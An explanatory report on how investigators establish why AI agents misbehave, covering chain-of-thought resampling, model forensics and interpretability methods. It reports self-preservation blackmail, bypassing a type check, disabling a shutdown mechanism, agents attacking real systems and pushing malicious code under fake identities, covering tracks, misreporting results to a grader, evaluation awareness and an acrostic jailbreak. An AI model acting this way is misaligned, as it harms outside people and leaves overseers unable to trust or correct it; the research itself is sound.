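D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The condition *T* ≉ *S* means that the new sentence differs in meaning from the old one. A program checks this by converting both sentences into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. In the worked example, the importance is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.33.

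Researchers tested a fairly small model on ten hard maths problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, and examined one right and one wrong solution to each. Sentences in which the model made a plan, or expressed doubt and went back over earlier work, had larger effects than those in which it recalled a fact or did a calculation.

An older method gives a different result. Researchers stop the model after each sentence, force it to answer and check how the answer has changed. By that measure, the calculations matter most. One of the problems shows why the results can differ. The model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts towards 20, counting four for each digit, but the right answer is 19 because the first 6 needs only three. If the model decides to check by converting the number, the arithmetic that follows is almost entirely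 determined. The arithmetic appears more important when the model is forced to answer, while the decision to check appears more important under resampling. The decision is more useful to an investigator who wants to know where a run could have gone differently.

Certain parts of the network also gave planning and doubting sentences more attention, which is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. This evidence from inside the model supports the finding only modestly, since the correlation between the attention a sentence received and its effect on later sentences was about 0.22.

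### Self-preservation and blackmail

In a follow-up, *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to a harmful act. They used a scenario Anthropic devised, in which a model plays Alex, an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive called Kyle is going to wipe Alex at five o'clock and is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by threatening to expose the affair. In their reasoning before the threat, they may write sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which most readers would take as the motive.

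Macar and colleagues took 20 chains of thought from each of four models, all ending in blackmail, and generated 100 continuations per sentence to measure how much each sentence affected the outcome. Sentences about self-preservation had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003, which in a case with two outcomes is roughly the difference between blackmailing 60% of the time and 57%. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email to Kyle about exposing the affair, mattered more. The researchers suggest that the decision came from noticing the leverage and planning how to use it, and that the talk of survival was mostly rationalisation.

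The researchers call this a null finding and don't claim that the models had no drive to preserve themselves. Their caution is justified because when they removed a sentence about survival, the emails announcing the wipe were still in the prompt, so the model could still respond to the threat without mentioning it. The experiment shows that stating the motive made little difference. Testing whether the threat itself made a difference would require changing the prompt.

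### When a deleted idea comes back

Models often restate an idea after someone deletes it, which can make an important idea look unimportant. In the worked example, suppose the idea in the deleted sentence comes back in 30 of the 100 continuations, and 18 of those 30 end in the harmful act. Only 2 of the other 70 do, or about 3%. Compared with keeping the sentence, the chance of harm is 40 points lower across all 100 continuations, but 57 points lower across the 70 where the idea stays absent.

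Each time a deleted sentence's idea reappeared in the model's reasoning, Macar and colleagues deleted it again. They call the number of deletions needed before the idea stayed away the sentence's resilience. Statements about self-preservation usually disappeared after one to four deletions, fewer than any other kind. Before this correction, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important in the blackmail runs, and planning stood out only afterwards.

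The correction has a weakness, because it keeps only the continuations in which the idea never returned. In some of them, the model may have turned to a harmless plan for another reason and then not needed the idea. This could account for part of the 57 points in the example, so an investigator should report both figures.

### Why hand-written edits mislead

Earlier researchers often inserted a sentence of their own, such as "Wait, this would be wrong", into the model's reasoning to see what it did next. This method is simple, but the result can be misleading because the model might never have written that sentence at that point. Macar and colleagues compared three kinds of inserted sentence (written by hand, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in a different run) with sentences the model itself produced at that point. To get the model's own sentences, they had it write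 many possible next sentences and chose one that expressed the meaning they wanted, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

Foreign sentences had almost no effect on how often the models blackmailed, while the models' own sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The foreign sentences often didn't fit the surrounding text, and the models ignored or quickly overrode them. In the blackmail runs, a hand-written sentence had no visible effect on the text just after it 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the model's own. An investigator who inserted a warning by hand and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the agent would have gone ahead whatever it had thought. Using the model's own sentences is better, but it can only test thoughts that the model has some chance of writing.

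### Causes that no sentence states

Resampling can also help when the real cause never appears in the text. Macar and colleagues collected 40 chains of thought in which a model had followed a wrong hint about a professor's opinion without mentioning it. They copied the opening of each one into a fresh prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the text, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back and check. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint.

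Some researchers use the term "nudged reasoning" for cases where the model really is reasoning, but with a bias. Investigators who search the written reasoning for the one false or decisive sentence may not find it.

The same thing happened when a model decided whether to interview job applicants. Its decisions varied with the ethnicity and gender that the applicant's name suggested, which models virtually never mention. Macar and colleagues estimated that on average 77.5% of the difference passed through the sentences the model wrote. For example, the name made some points about the same résumé more likely to come up. This estimate is weaker evidence than the resampling because it comes from a statistical model of which sentences correlated with which decisions, and a sentence can correlate with a decision without causing it. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection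 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier text had already determined it.

Finding a bias of this kind takes hundreds of chains of thought, with and without the suspected cause. Resampling even one text thoroughly takes a lot of computation. The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations per sentence means about 14,400 continuations for one maths problem, and an agent's overnight run is far longer. Investigators also need the complete chain of thought and a way to restart the model in the middle of it. Several leading developers show customers only a summary, so an outside investigator can't do this work on those models without the developer's help.

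## How do investigators tell a mistake from a knowing violation?

Suppose a company catches its agent deleting the code that monitors it. The agent may only have wanted to make the program faster. If so, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should prevent a repeat. If the agent wanted to escape monitoring, it would probably work around the filter too, and the company would need a stronger and more expensive remedy. The company therefore has to find out why the agent deleted the code, and the agent's written reasoning may not reveal its real motive.

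*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, uses the term "model forensics" for establishing why a model took a worrying action. It defines a bad action as misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. The definition refers to intent because users never write down everything they want, so an agent can obey every instruction and still knowingly do something its user would object to.

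### Why one act fits many motives

Investigators have to infer a motive from an action, and several motives usually fit the same action. Some of these motives would never occur to someone used to investigating people. In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 found fake defamatory articles about Anthropic in its web search results and gave the user invented results instead. The model looked like it was lying to protect its maker, but Anthropic concluded that it had taken the articles for text planted by an attacker to manipulate it, which it had been trained to ignore.

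Investigators can list the possible motives, find a situation where those motives would lead to different behaviour, and run the model in it. The essay illustrates this with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers asked it to add an automatic check for type errors to a software library. Type errors are places where the code uses the wrong kind of data. They also asked it to add a small marker file and commit that file, which means saving it to the project's permanent record. The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The model could either fix them all or bypass the check, which the request did not allow. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

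The model's chain of thought often included remarks like "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". It also included arguments that the model's approach was more proper than the user's. The remarks about effort suggest laziness, but the arguments could come from a model that sincerely misread the request. The researchers tested three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
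| The model is avoiding work | With fewer errors to fix, it should cheat less often | The rate fell smoothly as the number of errors fell |
| The model wrongly thinks it should leave the errors alone | Asked about the same situation in the third person, it should sometimes advise leaving them | It never did |
| The model knows the developer would disapprove | Allowed to choose how much of its work a reviewer sees, it should pick a narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work | It did not |

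The first two results are fairly good evidence that the model was avoiding work and had not misread the request. The third is much weaker evidence, because the researchers looked for a cover-up and did not find one. The model may have suspected a test, not understood that a narrow review would hide the workaround, or been willing to skip work but not to conceal that it had. The researchers conclude that the laziness was real and that they have no substantial evidence of misalignment, but they say they could easily be wrong.

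Their test is also narrower than their definition. A model could know that its user would disapprove and still hide nothing, and the choice of reviews would not reveal that knowledge. The second result even counts slightly against the model, since it always gave the right advice about someone else's work.

### Alarming behaviour with milder explanations

The essay collects ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. One is the blackmail scenario. In one version, the prompt included an instruction for the model to analyse its situation and "what that situation implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". When researchers deleted this harmless-looking instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's rate of blackmail fell from 86% to 18%.

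That result is strong evidence of what set off the behaviour, but it provides very little evidence of what the model knew. Nothing in it suggests that the model thought blackmail was acceptable, and the model still blackmailed someone nearly one time in five without the sentence.

A second case is better evidence of a mistake. Models working through maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, although their instructions said to allow it. They had also been told to finish the problems, and the behaviour disappeared when researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority. If the models had been acting out of self-preservation, as it first appeared, they would have had no reason to change their behaviour after this clarification.

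The third case involves Kimi K2 Thinking again. The researchers asked it to write a prompt that would make an older model, GPT-3.5, better at maths in general, and gave it a set of problems to check its progress. It often wrote material from those problems into the prompt, which raises the score without improving general maths ability. When the software made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. The researchers attributed the behaviour to poor judgement, not reward hacking. This is plausible, but a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if it had to report on itself.

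The researchers picked the ten cases to show that alarming behaviour can be innocent, so the cases can't show how often it is. They do justify some scepticism about a single shocking transcript. The researchers expect that scepticism to make real misalignment hard to prove, particularly if a capable model misbehaves only when it has a plausible excuse.

### Anthropic revises its account

Investigators had to apply these ideas to real incidents in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs. Anthropic had missed another set of runs with internet access, which it found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Those runs contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

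Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, but an AI reviewer can be misled. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought and found that they would have missed the most serious of the four incidents, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

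In each test, the agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from an invented organisation's network. According to the prompt, the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The prompt also didn't specify which systems the agent could attack. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. That would be a mistake by the essay's definition.

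Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, withdrew this claim. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong statements about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had since paused the transcripts at many points to question the model, resampled edited versions of them, and used tools that interpret activations. They still trusted the chain of thought and the model's answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting those. That ranking is a little uncomfortable, because both depend on the model reporting its reasons honestly, and the July error came from relying on the chain of thought.

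They studied three of the incidents in depth, each with a different model, and reached a different view of each.

Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour comes closest to a mistake. The model recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and its name matched the fictional target's. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead with it much less often. Its behaviour was still reckless, since it almost never questioned the assumption.

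An internal research model used about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet it could see was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company off limits and stopped attacking it. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its restraint may have been luck, which the transcript alone could not show. They also offered it a way to abandon the task without penalty, just after its original target had gone offline. It accepted every time, which suggests that it had carried on partly because it had no acceptable way to give up.

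### The hardest case

The third model, Claude Mythos 5, worried Anthropic most. Its chain of thought contained repeated statements that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic tested this belief in several ways.

- **Could the model read the evidence?** The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real just three times, or about 1% of actions.
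- **Did its answers change over time?** Soon after it had settled on its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that it might be affecting real systems. By the time it carried the plan out, it almost never did.
- **Did better evidence change its behaviour?** At the point where it was about to commit to the plan, added signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it noted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at around 45%. One rerun contained the phrase "proceeding regardless".
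- **Did anything stop it?** A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet ended the original plan in every rerun, though in 22% of them the model went looking for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Anthropic describes Mythos 5's problem as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. An honest mistake should weaken as the evidence against it grows, but Mythos 5's hardly did until the evidence left no room for doubt. A model that knew its targets were real and didn't care should have ignored the last line too, but Mythos 5 didn't. Criminal law has a category between accident and intent for people who ignore an obvious risk, and investigators of AI models seem to need one too.

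Momentum may be part of the explanation. When the researchers inserted a message restating which systems were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if that message was the last thing it had read. When it had taken three more turns after reading the message, it stopped in only 40%. The other two models showed the same pattern. So an investigator who finds a clear prohibition early in a transcript can't assume it still had much influence hundreds of steps later.

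### The UK test of Mythos 5

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July 2026. Its August *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and another model did so in one of its runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The Institute wrote at the time that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

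The user's intent can be hard to determine when the instructions contain errors. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the network that the agent needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. This broke the instruction as written, but the challenge's designers had meant agents to use that route.

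The deception is ambiguous too. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. In the Kimi K2 experiment, a cover-up would have indicated that the model knew it was breaking the rules. But an agent that believes the maintainer is a character in the exercise may see deceiving that character as part of the exercise, and its operators could still read the whole transcript. Anthropic nonetheless called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

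Anthropic and the Institute published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the worst run in depth and then the other eight. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic rated the case about as serious as Mythos 5's earlier intrusion, although the agent strayed somewhat less from its task because it tried permitted methods first.

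The Institute concentrated on what the agent would have done with better information. An agent that works for many hours produces more text than its model can take in, so from time to time it writes a summary of its work and continues from that. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used these summaries for an experiment:

1. They took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, and removed words such as "persona" that wrongly implied the maintainer was fictional.
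2. They added up to 16 pieces of information, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet was real.
3. They let the model carry on for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the real internet, and recorded whether it continued the attack or prepared to.
4. Separately, they asked the model from the same starting point whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

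With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. It usually stopped when the researchers also added a section stating DO NOT ATTACK, though it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The evidence alone changed what the model wrote about its situation but did not reliably change what it did, which agrees well with Anthropic's findings.

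Taken literally, this is a knowing violation, because the model could state the harm and went ahead. But the question may have prompted a thought the model would not otherwise have had. Across the models Järviniemi and colleagues tested, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. They suggest that training models to behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't check this without details of the training.

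Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. This finding depends on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models' actions clearly conflicted with their answers.

The researchers also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project, though many real developers keep such files. In about a third, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so anyone blocking the solution must be part of the exercise. That argument assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported continuing, and they call this pattern motivated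 reasoning.

The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the maintainer was real and arguments for the wrong answer were always more likely to be bad. The comparison between models is more persuasive. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company, which a lack of ability can't explain.

### Do models have motives at all?

Calling a model lazy, or saying that it knew better, assumes that it has something like a person's coherent motives. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* considers the objection that a model may not have them. One part of a network might drive an action while another part represents the same action as wrong. The underlying language model might also push the text in directions that have little to do with the assistant character it plays. If so, blackmail in one scenario might reveal almost nothing about how the model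 would behave in another.

The researchers reply that investigators can define a motive by its usefulness, as a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations, without settling what the model is like inside. Laziness counts as a motive in the Kimi K2 case because it correctly predicted that the model would cheat less when there was less work to avoid. The researchers also found that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheats at puzzles and that prompting barely stops it, but that nearly all the cheating disappears when the model plays against a human. That pattern helps someone decide where the model is safe to use, regardless of what, if anything, the model wants.

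The reply works better for motives than for knowledge, and the definition of misalignment depends on knowledge. If knowing something means using that information to guide behavior, then Mythos 5 knew about the harm when it answered questions but mostly did not when it acted. There may be no single answer to whether such a model made a mistake or committed a knowing violation. Investigators can still report which information stopped it and which did not.

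### When the model suspects a test

All these experiments place a model in an artificial situation, and the model may notice. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two suspicions that distort the results. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would never do to real people, which makes it look worse than it is. If it thinks someone is testing its ethics, it may behave well for that reason and look better than it is.

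The Institute and Anthropic disagree mainly about how to read the evidence on the second suspicion. The Institute ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 1%, 0.3% and 0% of runs, respectively. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the drop. The Institute won't confidently credit the training, because the possibility of an alignment test came up far more often in the newer models' chains of thought than in Mythos 5's, where it appeared in 2% of runs.

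Anthropic's re-creation of its earlier incident gave much higher figures for some of the same models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did in roughly 30%. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% means. The two sets of tests used different scenarios and definitions of harm, so the gap between 30% and 1% shows how much the results depend on the set-up and doesn't mean that either figure is wrong.

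Sometimes a re-creation is unusable because the model suspects it isn't real. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so the Institute left it out of the main analysis of the July incident.

The problem is growing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (the Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which counts a transcript only if signals inside the network connect the suspicion to a choice the model made. By that measure, the figure was 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for the same model, compared with 32% for Opus 5. As *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave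 better or worse, or by how much, so nobody can correct for the effect.

Models also make the opposite error and take real work for a simulation. OpenAI found statements that the work was simulated in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour as important evidence against a model even if the model wrote that nothing around it was real. In July, Mythos 5 wrote that a real person was not real.

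## What can be read from inside the network, and why is attribution hard?

A model writes both its chain of thought and its answers to questions, and either can mislead. The activations inside the network are more direct evidence, because investigators can change one and see what the model does differently. But an activation is a long list of unlabelled numbers, so investigators first have to find out what the numbers represent and which of them affected the outcome.

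The tools for this depend on how the network is laid out. Text passes through a stack of layers, and at each token every layer adds its results to a running total. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each token. After the last layer, the network turns the total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and these scores determine each token's probability.

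### Copying an activation from one run into another

Activation patching applies the counterfactual test inside the network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Researchers can use the method to find where the model handles the landmark.

1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and save its activations.
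2. Run it on a prompt that differs only in the landmark, "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris".
3. During this second run, overwrite one activation with the saved one and let the model finish.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome", and repeat for other activations.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give a widely used score:

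recovery = (M_patched − M_Louvre) / (M_Colosseum − M_Louvre).

M measures the output, here as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Recovery is near 1 when the copied activation restores almost all of the original behaviour, and near 0 when it makes little difference. The table gives invented figures for one activation, copied in both directions.

| Run | Logit of "Rome" minus logit of "Paris" |
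|---|---|
| Colosseum prompt | 4 |
| Louvre prompt | −4 |
| Louvre prompt with the Colosseum activation | 2 |
| Colosseum prompt with the Louvre activation | 3 |

The Colosseum activation has a recovery of (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. On the Louvre prompt, "Paris" is about 55 times as likely as "Rome", but copying in the activation makes "Rome" about 7 times as likely as "Paris". The activation is therefore nearly sufficient for the answer. But copying the Louvre activation into the Colosseum run removes only (4 − 3) / 8 of the difference, or about 13%, so the activation is hardly necessary. Both results can hold if another part of the network also carries information about the landmark. The opposite happens when the answer needs two parts at once. Overwriting either part ruins the answer, but restoring only one doesn't repair it.

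The test can find only activations that respond to a difference between the two prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre finds those that respond to the landmark, while translating the Colosseum prompt into Italian would find those that respond to the language. In the invented case of the agent that found a security flaw, investigators might compare the transcript up to the crash at step 41 with a copy in which the program times out instead. They would find the activations that respond to this difference, but not causes that both transcripts share, such as a general habit of pursuing anything unusual.

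Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring logits because the parts of a network add to them more or less directly. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point, so measuring probabilities can make equal contributions look very different.

### Finding units with a meaning

Patching shows where a difference matters, but not what the numbers represent. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a pattern across many neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough for each concept to have its own.

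Researchers look for these patterns, which they call features, with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that they train on activations collected from a large amount of text. It learns a dictionary of features, many more than the activation has numbers, and describes each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. If h is the activation, D the dictionary and z the list of weights, training minimises the average of

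‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of the activation. The second penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the dictionary has three features: "bug" is (1, 0), "Python" is (0, 1) and "exploitable flaw" is (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times "bug" plus 1.6 times "Python", and also 2 times "exploitable flaw". Both descriptions are exact, but the weights add up to 2.8 in the first and 2 in the second, so training favours the second. This preference assumes that a network uses only a few concepts at a time, which the two numbers don't prove.

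Researchers name the autoencoder's features, usually by reading passages in which a feature is most active, and they make mistakes. Anthropic's researchers at first took one arithmetic feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They discovered the error because they could test every two-digit sum. No complete test exists for a feature labelled "deception" or "exploitable flaw".

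### Mapping how features interact

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) went on to map how features affect one another, using diagrams they call attribution graphs. They first trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the output of the blocks of neurons. They then replaced the neurons with the transcoder's features to create what they call a replacement model. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones, so the graph doesn't have to repeat the same concept at every layer.

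The replacement only approximates the original model. For a small 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy ones. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and reuse the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original's output. It may still compute it differently, so Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model.

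The nodes of the graph are active features, the tokens of the prompt, error terms and possible outputs. The edge from a source s to a target t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activity of the source and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its input. For example, a source with activity 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5, another with activity 2 and a weight of −0.4 contributes −0.8, and the target receives 0.7 in total. It becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the less influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

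One of the clearest graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path uses the rough size of the numbers to estimate a sum of about 92. Another uses the last digits, and a "6 + 9" feature on it promotes answers ending in 5. Together they produce 95. To test this, the researchers set the features for the final 6 to the negative of their normal value, and Haiku confidently answered 98. That fits the graph, because the rough-size path was still intact and 9 + 9 ends in 8. But when they did the same to the final 9, Haiku answered 91 instead of the expected 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The two paths are probably real, but the graph doesn't fully capture how they combine.

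Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used graphs on a case closer to an investigation. A user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a harmless phrase and asked how to make one. Haiku wrote out the word, began to answer, and refused only in the next sentence. According to the graph, separate features each promoted one part of the word, and the model never represented the whole word before writing it. Even after Haiku wrote the word, features for bombs were active but features for a request to make one were not. When the researchers activated one of these missing features at that word, Haiku could refuse immediately, which is good evidence that the feature's inactivity explains the delay. The graph alone couldn't have shown which features were missing, because it includes only active ones. The researchers got the idea for the test by comparing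 it with the graph for a direct request, which Haiku refuses.

A graph can also expose a false chain of thought. Haiku had to multiply a cosine by 5 but could not calculate the cosine. The user had told it that their answer was 4, and Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that this number came from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5, so Haiku had worked backwards from the suggested answer. The reason it relied on the suggestion remained unexplained.

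These are the successful cases, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Making a graph also requires access to the model's weights. Outsiders can use the software that accompanies Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) to make graphs for some popular models with public weights, but for most leading models they depend on the developer.

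### Turning activations into sentences

Reading a graph takes hours of expert work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that produces ordinary sentences. It uses two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation and writes a short description. The reconstructor receives only that description and produces a reconstruction of the activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction closely matches the original, on the theory that a description must contain much of the same information as the activation if it can be used to rebuild it.

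The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers' reconstructor scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A description can produce a high score without being true or even readable. So that the descriptions would start out in readable English, the researchers first trained both networks on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they acknowledge may have introduced biases.

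Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6, to find out why the model misreported its tools' results. In one test, the model had to solve a sum with a code tool that the testers had rigged. The tool returned 492, but the model reported 491, the right answer, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later drew on that number. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported this explanation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the question, and they outweighed the feature for the tool's result.

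A second case comes from the system card, or published safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the attack on HAWK. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Its written output gave no reason. The descriptions of its activations contained explicit reasoning about a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. The script alone was enough to show that the line was false, but the descriptions make an innocent slip less likely.

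Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a simpler test with Opus 4.6 to look for evidence that such descriptions identify causes. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. With this change, the model gave odd numbers much more often. But its original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and did not appear when they ran the test on the public version.

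The descriptions also contain made-up details. One described a passage on Korean history as referring to a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Investigators can catch this kind of error by checking the text, but they have no comparable way to check a statement about what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a passage's general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They tested these patterns only on statements about the text, so applying them to statements about a model's motives means assuming that they hold there too.

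A trial investigation tested the method on a version of Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored it, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents that could read the descriptions sometimes identified the hidden goal without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and not the goal that connected them.

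It is less clear how much these tools add to an ordinary transcript. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI agents predicted how a model would behave under changed conditions. The agents did no better with tools for reading activations than with the transcript alone. Another study found that a system with no access to the activations could pass the standard tests of such tools. Investigators could write down what the transcript suggests before they examine the activations, then credit the activations only with what they add.

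### One concept, many features

Sparse features only partly solve the problem of neurons that mix several concepts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and the features became narrower as the dictionary grew. A broad feature can also develop gaps where narrower ones take over, so that it represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

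This makes negative results hard for an investigator to interpret. If suppressing a feature labelled "exploitable flaw" doesn't change what the agent does, the concept may be irrelevant, or other features with much the same meaning may still be active. Researchers usually group related features and change them together, but the grouping depends on their judgement. Several teams are working on dictionaries that hold both broad and narrow features.

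### Parts that take over from one another

Networks also have backup parts that can take over when another part is disabled. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, given sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Certain attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. When researchers disabled one of these heads, another that normally contributed little did the copying instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a later experiment in which such backups made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, if a part normally adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6, and an investigator who relied on that drop would put the part's contribution at less than a third of its true size.

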